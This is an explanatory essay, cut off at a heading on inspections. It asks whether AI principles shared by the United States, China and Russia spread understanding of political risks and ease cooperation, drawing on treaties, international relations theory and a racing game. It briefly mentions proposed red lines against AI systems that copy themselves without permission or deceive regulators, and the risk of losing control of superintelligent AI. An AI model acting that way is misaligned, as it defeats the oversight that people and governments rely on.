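# Shared AI principles between rival states: can they spread knowledge of political risks and build cooperation?

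## What international AI principles are and which rivals have signed them

International AI principles are general joint statements by governments on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. Typical principles are that AI systems should be safe, that people should be able to find out how a system reached a decision about them, and that a human should be able to overrule it. Governments began to adopt such statements in 2019. By the end of 2024, the United States, China and Russia had each accepted several of them, while the United States and China were also competing to lead in the technology.

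The principles are not legally binding. Their possible effects between rivals depend partly on the kind of agreement, because governments can write down the same aim in very different ways.

### One aim in several forms

Human oversight, for example, is the aim that a person should be able to understand what an AI system is doing and stop it if necessary. Two rival governments might both worry about AI systems that run national electricity grids and want people to be able to step in.

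The loosest form of international AI principle is a *broad principle*, a general, non-binding statement of how people should develop or use AI, with no detailed duties and no inspections. One example is in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Under its current wording, those who build and run AI should put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", in a manner appropriate to the context. A government can claim to follow this principle whether it has an engineer watch the power grid's AI system day and night or has an official look through the logs once a year.

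*Soft law* refers to international commitments that states accept politically but that no court or treaty enforces. Under the OECD's own rules, its Decisions bind members, while its Recommendations are "not legally binding" and carry only an expectation that governments will do their best. Broad principles are usually soft law, but soft law can also be much more exact. For example, our two governments could promise in a joint statement that by 1 January each will name an official with the power to disconnect the AI system from the grid, and will tell the other who it is. Everyone could see whether they had kept the promise, but no one could take them to court for breaking it.

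A *technical standard* is an agreed specification or procedure that lets systems work together or lets people test them in the same way. For example, engineers might specify that an AI system must return control to its operators within two seconds of a stop command, and describe how to test this. Laboratories in Beijing and Virginia should then get the same result from the same system. Companies can adopt a standard voluntarily, and they have to follow it only when a law or contract requires it.

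A *treaty* binds the states that join it under international law. In this example, it might require each party to forbid grid operators to use an AI system that fails the two-second test. Treaties can also be vague. According to the legal survey *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), the first binding international agreement to regulate AI was a convention that the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, adopted in May 2024. Its stated aim, to keep AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", is as general as anything from the OECD, but the parties have a legal duty to take measures towards it.

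So far neither government can tell whether the other is keeping its word. For that they need *verification*, a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. For example, each might let the other's inspectors into two control rooms a year, at 48 hours' notice, to give the stop command and time what happens. Negotiators can attach verification to a treaty or, in a weaker form, to a political promise. The nearest equivalent in the OECD text is a reporting requirement, with no inspections. One of the organisation's committees must tell its governing Council how countries are carrying out the Recommendation, within five years of its latest revision and at least every ten years after that.

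### The risks, and two separate questions

AI principles cover many harms, from biased software to accidents. Two kinds of risk most directly affect how rival states treat each other.

*Political risks* are ways AI could damage a political order, such as election manipulation, concentrated power, unrest or crises between states. For example, a ruler who used AI for most surveillance and policing would need far fewer loyal officials, and could order a crackdown that human officials might have refused to carry out.

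*Information risks* are ways AI could corrupt what people and governments believe, such as mass persuasion, forged evidence and covert influence campaigns. If someone released a forged recording of a general ordering missile crews to get ready during a naval standoff, and the other side believed it, an information risk would become a political one. The meeting record in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* includes a more everyday example. In March 2024, the US ambassador warned the United Nations that AI-generated content could undercut the integrity of political debate, in a year when countries with more than half of the world's population were choosing their leaders.

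Shared principles might help against such dangers in two ways. Negotiating and signing a text about a risk might help officials, experts and the public in each country understand it better. It might also lead to practical cooperation, such as joint testing of models, warnings about accidents, a crisis hotline or agreed limits on what each side builds.

Shared AI principles could spread knowledge of political risks without building cooperation. Suppose Washington and Beijing both come to understand exactly how a forged recording could set off a crisis. They might develop detection tools together. Or each might conclude that forgery is a useful weapon, that the other side has surely noticed this too, and that it had better not fall behind. The outcome depends on what each government wants and whether it trusts the other to hold back. States can also cooperate without much shared understanding,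 as when two of them set up a hotline while disagreeing about what is likely to cause an emergency.

### The texts of 2019 to 2024

Governments wrote many sets of AI principles in these years. Some came from a single camp, such as the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of rich democracies welcomed in October 2023, and the Global AI Governance Initiative that China's president, Xi Jinping, introduced the same month. The six below were the main attempts to include more than one camp, or became the basis for such an attempt.

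| Text | Adopted | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| G20 AI Principles | June 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UNESCO recommendation | November 2021 | No (not a member then) | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| US-led UN resolution | March 2024 | Yes (led) | Yes (co-sponsor) | Yes (by consensus) |
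| China-led UN resolution | July 2024 | Yes (by consensus) | Yes (led) | Yes (by consensus) |

The OECD principles came first. Agence Europe reported that 42 countries signed them on 22 May 2019, 36 of them OECD members, including the United States but not China. The OECD now counts 47 adherents. Neither China nor Russia was among the eight non-members that had joined by December 2023 (OECD, 2024). A typical provision is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". In May 2024 the members added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, along with clauses on misinformation and information integrity.

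China and Russia accepted much of the 2019 version through the G20, a forum of large economies to which they and the United States belong. The AI principles that the G20 (2019) issued on 9 June of that year follow the OECD's closely and share the line that those who build and run AI "should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". In the opening sentence, the G20 "supports" the section on values but only "takes note of" the section on government policy, which contains the clauses on international cooperation and global technical standards. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a text means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The G20 text predates the OECD's revision and does not mention disinformation or shutting systems down.

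Of the early texts, the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has the most members. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reported that all 193 member states, including China, adopted it in November 2021; Russia was also a member. UNESCO (2021) asked them to apply it "on a voluntary basis". The recommendation went further than the OECD's principles on human oversight. Kaushik (2021), an AI policy researcher, highlights in a summary its rule that people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. The members also agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, though Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of them were using it for mass surveillance at the time.

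The United States had no say in the UNESCO text because it had formally left the agency on 1 January 2019. When the Biden administration later argued for rejoining, one of its reasons was to help shape UNESCO's norms on AI, according to UN News (2023). Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025) reported that the country rejoined in July 2023 in an effort to curb Chinese influence there. The Trump administration then announced another withdrawal, which takes effect at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

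Britain hosted a summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023, which produced the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including the United States and China but not Russia. The declaration focuses on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and its signatories named disinformation among the dangers that such models may amplify. Their agenda has two items, which match the two questions above. On knowledge, they committed to "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks". On action, they agreed that countries would make their "respective" policies and collaborate "as appropriate", since their approaches might differ.

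In 2024 the United States and China each took a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. The American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), passed on 21 March. Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024) reported that US officials had spent more than 40 hours negotiating, with "lots of heated conversations" with Russia, China and others. China was not among the 55 countries that proposed the draft but later co-sponsored it. Russia also backed the text, according to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote, meaning no delegation insisted on one. This is a weaker sign of agreement than a signature, since a government with doubts can keep quiet. The resolution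 sets goals and principles but creates no rules, and on oversight it encourages states to promote "human oversight, such as, for example, through review of automated decisions".

The UN General Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July, also without a vote and with American support. It is about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, equipment and money to use AI. Its most pointed phrase is a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The resolution reuses much of the wording of the American text from March, but cuts a long list of what badly designed or malicious AI could do, including to "undermine information integrity". In the Chinese text, the same sentence ends by saying that such AI "could pose potential risks and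 challenges". The Chinese text has no clause on human oversight or disinformation.

Political risks get less attention than information risks in these documents. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Chinese resolution mentions elections, the concentration of power or AI-driven crises between states, and the American resolution's list of dangers omits all three.

### What the two leading powers compete over

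American and Chinese companies are racing to build the most capable AI models, which require large numbers of advanced chips, and the US government has tried to limit China's supply. In June 2024, between the two UN resolutions, the US Treasury proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that on the day the Chinese resolution passed, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role and said that China looked forward to more cooperation on AI. Fu also called on Washington to lift what he called sanctions, and said that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. The phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment was therefore both a principle for AI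 and part of the dispute over chips and investment.

Both countries also want AI for their armed forces, but the two resolutions were written to cover only civilian uses. The United States had drafted a separate, non-binding declaration on responsible military use, which 54 countries had backed by 2024. The General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia opposed two more when a committee of the Assembly took them up in November 2025.

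## The case that shared principles spread knowledge and ease cooperation

Some writers on AI policy argue that rivals should agree on principles even while they compete over chips, investment and military AI. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, argued that governments should settle basic principles before designing any rules. They also proposed an international scientific body to assess AI's risks, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give climate negotiators a common base of facts. They wrote that "effective policymaking will be impossible" if nobody can agree what AI is or how much harm it could do.

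Other advocates think rivals often misread each other. Gabbott's 2023 essay, *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, describes a paper in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and other researchers in Cambridge and Beijing argued that misunderstandings damage trust between cultures more than people tend to suppose. Gabbott's own example is China's 2017 AI plan. In one English translation, China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, and Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, told a summit in 2017 that China would dominate the industry. According to the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, the plan meant only that China should become one such centre among others.

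These advocates say less about how a page of general aims would change what a government does. Older research on international relations, much of it about trade, weapons and the environment, suggests four ways it could.

### Experts carry ideas into governments

Politicians who face a new technical problem often do not know what is in their own country's interest. If AI can forge a general's voice, a government could seek limits on forgery tools everywhere or try to get better tools than its rival has. The better choice depends on how a forgery would affect a real crisis, which few ministers know.

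Haas (1992) built a theory on this gap in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. An *epistemic community* is a network of experts whom governments consult and who share beliefs about causes and remedies, as well as values and standards for judging evidence. Haas thought that these shared values and standards would lead the experts to withdraw from a debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, while an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over the ozone layer, for example, atmospheric scientists who worked in industry stuck to their findings even though these hurt their own company.

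The process has three steps, which Haas called uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. It often starts with a shock, such as an accident or an alarming discovery, that makes leaders realise they do not understand a problem and ask for advice. Experts then explain what causes what. Their explanation may change what leaders want as well as how they try to get it, because a minister who learns that a chemical destroys the ozone layer now has a reason to ban it. Finally, members of the network take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international organisations, where their view of the problem becomes part of routine work. If the network has members in several countries, their governments hear the same account and may move towards the same policy. The cases in the journal issue include whaling, the ozone layer and, in a study by Emanuel Adler, nuclear arms control.

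For AI, this suggests that a declaration matters mainly for the work it sets up. For example, the Bletchley Declaration's commitment to shared scientific work gives researchers a reason to meet and a way to reach ministers. One candidate for the network is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between American and Chinese scientists described in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). In one joint statement, the scientists proposed "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves without permission or deceive regulators. If Haas is right, claims like these should appear first in the scientists' statements, then in official assessments in both Washington and Beijing, and then in policy. They should spread fastest after a shock and on subjects where officials have not yet made up their minds.

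Haas thought that the distribution of power between states still strongly limits experts' influence, and that politicians tend to decide on political grounds when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions. Learning does not always lead to cooperation either. Haas noted that in talks on the international commodity trade, the experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the talks collapsed. Experts on AI persuasion could in principle reach a similar conclusion, for example that influence campaigns work well and cost the attacker little.

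### A shared text makes later deals cheaper

Governments also miss deals that would benefit both sides because neither can tell whether the other is honest. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that they are like buyers of used cars, who may turn down a fair offer because they cannot tell a good car from a bad one. His remedy is a *regime*, a set of principles, rules and procedures that states accept on some subject. A regime helps each state predict how the others will behave, spreads information more evenly and makes bargaining easier.

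Shared principles can ease cooperation without a court to enforce them. Keohane compared regimes to the informal understandings between large firms in the same industry, which nobody can enforce but which still give the firms stable expectations of one another. The main example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the World Trade Organization. Without GATT, a discriminatory tariff would have been a dispute between two countries, but under the agreement it was a violation that justified retaliation and could harm negotiations on many other subjects.

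Principles save time in such a system because, once states have settled them, it is "unnecessary to renegotiate them each time a specific question arises". Suppose the two governments with AI systems on their power grids want a hotline for accidents this year, joint tests next year and a procedure for suspected forgeries the year after. Without a common text, they might begin each round of talks by arguing about what an AI system is and whether people should be able to stop it. If they had already agreed on those points, they could start with practical details such as telephone numbers and test dates.

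If shared principles ease cooperation on AI, we should see later agreements borrow from earlier ones and take less time, and governments that break a principle face consequences in their other dealings. Borrowing has happened on a small scale, as China's UN resolution took some of its wording from the American one.

Keohane's theory supports principles more as the start of a regime than on their own. GATT had detailed rules and regular negotiations, and many of its leading members were military allies. Keohane also warned that talk is not the same as information, using the example of a used-car salesman. A declaration that AI should be safe does not help the United States or China find out what the other's laboratories are training.

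### An agreed text gives both sides the same place to stop

Sometimes two parties would accept any of several arrangements, as long as both choose the same one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often solve this problem by picking the option that stands out, called a *focal point*, because each expects the other to pick it too. Keohane gives the example of commuters who meet under the clock at Grand Central Station in New York only because everyone thinks of it.

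An agreed text can create a focal point. Suppose two rivals want to warn each other about serious AI accidents. Any deadline, whether 24 hours, 72 hours or a week, would be better than none, but officials could argue for months over which to choose. If a declaration that both have signed already mentions 72 hours, they will probably settle on that.

Something similar may be happening with how governments decide which AI systems need special scrutiny. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both use a marker of roughly 10²⁶ calculations in training, and that a draft American bill aims for a comparable threshold. The essay suggests that a band around this number could serve as an international reference point. Much of the number's appeal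 is that other governments are already using it. It is not a natural boundary between safe and dangerous systems, and it would need review as algorithms improve.

This mechanism depends on two conditions. The parties must care more about agreeing than about where the line falls, and they may not if a threshold would stop the leading side's next model while leaving the other side free to catch up. The text must also be specific enough for both sides to know where to stop. "Only a human may order a nuclear launch" meets that condition, but the OECD's wording on human oversight is too loose to do so.

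### Advocates, imitation and habit

Principles might also change what governments consider normal. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and argues that norms pass through a life cycle. First, advocates campaign for a new standard until a critical mass of states accepts it. After this tipping point, the standard spreads quickly in a "norm cascade", partly because states imitate each other. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it. Women's right to vote began as a demand in a handful of countries and eventually became an international norm.

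International texts can also help people who are losing a policy debate in their own country. An official in Beijing who wants stricter tests for AI models, or a senator in Washington who wants rules on forged campaign videos, could point out that their own government has already endorsed the aim.

If AI principles work this way, governments should start making excuses for breaking them before they start obeying them. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from changes in behaviour, and look for evidence of the norm in how governments justify their actions. The United States, for example, went to some trouble to explain why it needed landmines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if it had not recognised a growing norm against them. A government caught spreading AI-generated videos before a foreign election might likewise deny it or call it retaliation.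 That response would do little for the country it had targeted, but it would suggest that a norm was forming.

The weakness of this mechanism is that it is slow. Women's suffrage took generations to spread, while AI companies release new models every few months. Harmful norms can spread too. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that racial superiority and imperialism were once powerful norms, and the belief that a great power must win the AI race could spread in the same way.

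### A game of racing and restraint

All these mechanisms depend on rivals having some reason to hold back. A simple game with invented numbers shows when they have one. Two states each choose either to race, building powerful AI as fast as they can, or to hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing can also cause a disaster in which each state loses 100, whichever caused it. The probability of disaster is 0 if both hold back, *p* if one races and 1.5*p* if both race.

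The table gives the average result that a state can expect from each choice.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −10 − 100*p* |
| Race | 10 − 100*p* | −150*p* |

If the other state restrains, racing is better when 10 − 100*p* is more than 0, which means when *p* is below 0.1. If the other state races, racing is better when −150*p* is more than −10 − 100*p*, which means when *p* is below 0.2. So below 0.1 racing is better whatever the other does, and above 0.2 restraint is. Between 0.1 and 0.2, each state does best by copying the other. Here are the results at one value of *p* in each range:

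| *p* | Both restrain | The lone racer | The state that restrains alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 | −15 | −7.5 |
| 0.15 | 0 | −5 | −25 | −22.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −15 | −35 | −37.5 |

At 0.05 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both states race and expect to lose 7.5, although both would be better off if both restrained. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation between AI agents, attributes the failure to cooperate in such games to greed and fear. Here, greed is the prospect of winning 5 by racing alone, and fear is the prospect of losing 15 by restraining alone.

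At 0.15, greed no longer gives a state a reason to race, because even a lone racer expects to lose. Fear still does, since a state that expects its rival to race loses 22.5 by racing and 25 by holding back. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt or an Assurance Game, because each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will. At 0.25, fear is no longer a reason to race either, and a state should hold back even if it is certain its rival will race.

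Knowledge can change the game. Between the top row and the bottom row, the states have not become kinder or more trusting, and the prize for winning is the same, but they have learned that the danger is greater than they thought. This is the best argument for Haas's experts, and it matters most if governments now underestimate the risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suspect in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that they do, because policymakers without concrete experience of superintelligent AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But if research showed that *p* was 0.05 when both states had believed it was 0.15, that knowledge would destroy any restraint between them.

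The other lesson is that, in the middle range, each state also has to know what the other believes. If *q* is the probability that the other state will restrain itself, restraint is the better choice when *q* is at least 0.2/*p* − 1. The greater the danger that both states can see, the less sure each has to be of the other's restraint. At *p* = 0.12 a state needs to be two-thirds sure, at 0.15 one-third sure, and at 0.18 one-ninth sure.

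The size of the middle range depends on how much danger a second racer adds. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyses a similar game about AI systems that build better AI systems, and considers both extremes. If the second racer doubled the danger in the game above, the middle range would vanish, and restraint would be better at any *p* above 0.1. If the second racer added no danger, a state that expected its rival to race would race too, however great the danger, because holding back would not make anyone safer. According to the paper, the right model is probably somewhere between these extremes, as the game above is.

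In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found the same pattern with a much more detailed model. Two firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets too far ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In an *equilibrium*, neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. Racing is the only equilibrium at low risk and holding back is the only one at high risk, while both are equilibria at medium risk. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies, but they think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

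### When the two sides see different dangers

Suppose state A believes *p* is 0.15 and state B believes it is 0.05. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because it would rather lose 22.5 than 25. Both states therefore race, just as they would have if A had never learned of the danger.

If A wrongly assumes that B shares its view, it may hold back. It then loses 25 by its own estimate, while B expects to gain 5. If A's estimate is correct, B is mistaken and will lose 5 on average, but B does not know that. Even if A believed that *p* was 0.25, and so held back whatever B did, B would still race. A's restraint would cut the chance of disaster from 37.5% to 25% by A's estimate, but it would give B the lead.

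Two states can also fail to cooperate when they agree about *p*. Suppose both believe that *p* is 0.15, but A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B believes it is 0.05. A then sees at most a one-in-four chance that B will hold back. A needs at least a one-in-three chance to hold back itself, so it races. B may reason the same way about A.

This is a good argument for joint work in particular. If American and Chinese scientists write separate secret reports that both put *p* at 0.15, each government knows the danger but not what the other has concluded. If they write one report together and both governments endorse it publicly, each also learns something about the other's beliefs. Both racing and restraint are stable at 0.15, so the states still need some way to settle on restraint, the better of the two. A declaration that promises restraint could then act as a focal point. Advocates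 of dialogue make a similar point less formally. Siddiqui and colleagues write that cooperation between rivals usually begins with sustained talks in which they identify shared interests, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that American and Soviet scientists kept exchanging views at the Pugwash conferences even when their governments had little trust in each other.

### What the case assumes

The game treats each state as a single player that can decide to slow down. Chinese leaders may have enough control over their companies to do this. Bremmer and Suleyman doubted that Western governments did, so they wanted AI companies to sign international agreements alongside states.

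The case also assumes that a government's signature is evidence of what it believes. In the game, a state that believes *p* is 0.05 and intends to race gets 5 if its rival holds back and loses 7.5 if the rival does not. It therefore has a strong reason to sign a declaration in favour of restraint.

The prize for winning must also be small compared with the disaster. If a lone racer gained 50 and its rival lost 50, the two thresholds would rise from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 1. A state that expected its rival to race would then race at any level of danger. Bremmer and Suleyman conceded that Washington and Beijing saw AI as a contest only one side could win, and that each feared the other's lead more than the technology itself.

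Above all, the case assumes that both sides share the loss. By contrast, in the main version of *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, a disaster harms only the players who skipped safety precautions, though in a variant careful players also lose some of their winnings. Advocates of cooperation usually have in mind dangers that would hit everyone. The GCSP essay rests its case on outcomes that would be "catastrophic for all of them simultaneously", and Rendall and colleagues think that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race because either could lose control of a superintelligent system, with results that neither would escape. That reasoning does not apply to losses that fall on one side only, as when a covert AI propaganda campaign damages only the target's elections. If a lone racer bore none of the loss from a disaster, racing against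 a restrained rival would be worth 10 at every value of *p*, however well both sides understood the danger.

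## The case that rivalry empties shared principles

Sceptics doubt that rivals can use shared principles as advocates hope. A government that fears its rival more than it fears AI may turn down a deal that would make it safer, misrepresent what it knows, promise only what it already planned to do, and keep inspectors out. Political scientists and economists have studied each of these problems, mostly without AI in mind.

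### When a rival's gain looks like a threat

*Realists* in international relations start from the premise that no authority stands above states. They argue that a state can never be certain what others intend, that nobody is bound to rescue it, and that its safety depends on how its power compares with theirs. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) concluded that states must therefore care mainly about *relative gains*, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals, rather than how much they gain overall. A deal that makes two countries richer could still endanger the one that gains less if the other spends its extra wealth on weapons.

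Joseph Grieco, another realist, had put the idea into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them, and U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose two governments consider pooling their research on spotting dangerous behaviour in AI models. Both would have fewer accidents, but the follower would also learn how the leader's models work, so the leader gains 3 and the follower 5. If k is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1 to the leader, which refuses it and gives up a gain of 3.

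Concern for relative gains also changes the game of racing and restraint. In that game, a state that races alone gains 10, its rival loses 10, and a disaster costs each of them 100. The disaster leaves no gap between them because it hurts both equally, but racing alone puts a state 20 ahead. If each state gives the gap a weight of k, the lone racer's result rises by 20k and its rival's falls by 20k.

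| k | Value of the deal to the leader | Racing against a restrained rival pays if *p* is below | Racing against a racing rival pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | any level |

At *p* = 0.15, two states that look only at their own results can both hold back. With *k* at 0.5, they both race, and each expects to lose 22.5. In this example, restraint fails at a much lower level of rivalry than the research deal, which the leader would accept at any *k* below 1.5.

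*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a similar formula for the AI race, in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, each country cuts that work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for the harm from a disaster, so a country would cut safety work even if it did not care about its rival. The paper puts capability first because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control over AI as a future one. That may describe how governments think, but the paper assumes it without showing it.

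Grieco's own evidence came from trade rules that the United States and the European Community negotiated in the 1970s, which he examined in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990). The Europeans held back on the codes for technical standards and government purchasing, where they expected to gain, but less than the Americans. The two sides were allies, and Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be higher between adversaries and on subjects where gains turn easily into military power.

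The formula allows some deals in which the partner gains relatively more, although Grieco's summary of it was that a state will refuse them. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gave the example of a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. If k is 0.7, the first state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 and accepts. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Better terms can also make a deal acceptable. In the research deal, the leader would accept if the follower handed over more than 0.2 of its 5.

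Mearsheimer accepted that rivals sometimes cooperate. He explained the superpowers' Cold War arms control agreements as deals that roughly matched the balance of power and dealt with each side's fear of cheating. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that scholars should ask when relative gains matter, because their importance varies so much. They cited Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains are unlikely to have much effect if both sides stand to gain a lot, or if more than two states take part. They also argued that institutions can reassure states that the gains are even, for example by disclosing what each member of an alliance spends on its forces. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for students, draws on the political scientist Robert Powell to argue that how much a state worries about relative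 gains (k) depends on how threatened it is, so scholars need to explain k rather than treat it as fixed.

For AI, some of these conditions make cooperation harder and others make it easier. Two states lead the field and many advances have military uses, so k is probably high. But avoiding a disaster that would hit both states is a large gain, and neither can easily take more than its share of it.

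### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much an expert can tell a listener through cheap talk when the two want different things.

In their main example, the expert knows something the listener does not, such as how dangerous an AI system is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The listener chooses a level of precaution and wants it to match the danger, while the expert wants it to be higher than the danger by a fixed amount, b. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the chosen level and the level they want. The listener cannot check what the expert says.

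Suppose b is 0.1. If the listener believed exact figures, an expert who knew the danger was 0.4 would say 0.5. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the expert would then add 0.2, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

The expert can still credibly send one of two vague messages, "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for any danger above it. The listener responds to "low" with a precaution level of 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and to "high" with 0.65, the middle of the higher range. An expert who knows that the danger is 0.2 would like a level of 0.3. The only way to exaggerate is to say "high", but 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so the expert truthfully says "low".

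The largest possible number of distinct messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Difference in interests, b | Most messages possible | 2N(N − 1)b at that number | With one message more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

At 0.3 the expert would call every danger high, so the listener learns nothing.

This helps to explain why rivals' joint texts are vague. Each government would like the other to be more careful than the facts justify, so neither can take the other's exact warnings at face value. They can still learn something from a vague text, as they can from "low" and "high". Some messages are also more precise than others. With seven messages at b = 0.01, the lowest covers only about 2% of the scale and the highest about 26%. So if a rival is known to want you to be cautious, you learn more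 when it says a danger is small than when it says the danger is large.

The size of b probably depends on the subject. Two governments may want nearly the same precautions against accidents that would harm both. On covert influence campaigns, protecting one side takes away a tool the other could use, and once b reaches 0.25 even two messages are impossible. The declarations of 2023 and 2024 fit this pattern, since they contain much more about the general safety of AI systems than about elections or crises between states. But diplomats may also have left out awkward subjects to get many governments to agree.

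Promises are harder to believe than warnings. Whatever a state plans to do in the racing game, it does better if its rival holds back. Honest and dishonest states would therefore both sign a declaration of restraint, so their signatures do not distinguish them. The declaration can still be a focal point for two states that already lean towards restraint, but it cannot create that preference.

Keohane and Martin asked why major governments put money and reputation into international institutions if these have no effect. The question has more force for NATO than for a declaration with no budget and no duties. A promise is more informative when making it falsely would hurt the government that makes it. For example, a government that lets its rival's scientists watch a safety test gives up secrecy that a government with a hidden project would want to keep. Scientists can also check some claims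 about risk by repeating a published experiment, so they don't have to take the rival government's word for them.

### Promises that ask for little

Supporters of international agreements often point out that states keep most of them. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered that states tend to choose agreements that require little of them. They thought a better measure was an agreement's depth, or how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

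Suppose two rivals each promise that every year they will test ten powerful AI models before release. Each had already planned to test nine, so if both keep their promise, the agreement adds one test per country. If each had instead promised 40 tests and carried out 30, it would have kept only 75% of its promise but run 21 more tests than it had planned. The agreement with perfect compliance can therefore be the less useful one.

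Downs and colleagues thought that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a state has more to gain by breaking them. Broad AI principles have no enforcement, so on this view they are likely either to require little of states or to fail. The Bletchley Declaration requires little, since it leaves each country to make its own policies. UNESCO's rule against mass surveillance required more, and some members were already breaking it when they adopted it.

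However, deeper cooperation does not always require stronger enforcement. It does in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a state benefits from cheating on a restrained rival unless the punishment would outweigh the gain. In a Stag Hunt, a state does not benefit from such cheating. Moving from racing to restraint would still be a very deep change, but neither state would need to punish the other to sustain it, provided each was confident enough from the start that the other would show restraint.

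Shallow agreements can also lead to deeper ones, as GATT's tariff rules did over several decades. And the argument is only about behaviour, so officials may still learn something from a text that changes nothing their government does this year. A government's good record of following AI principles is weak evidence that the principles changed its behaviour. Much better evidence would be a sacrifice that the government had not planned to make before it signed.

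### Inspections that expose too much

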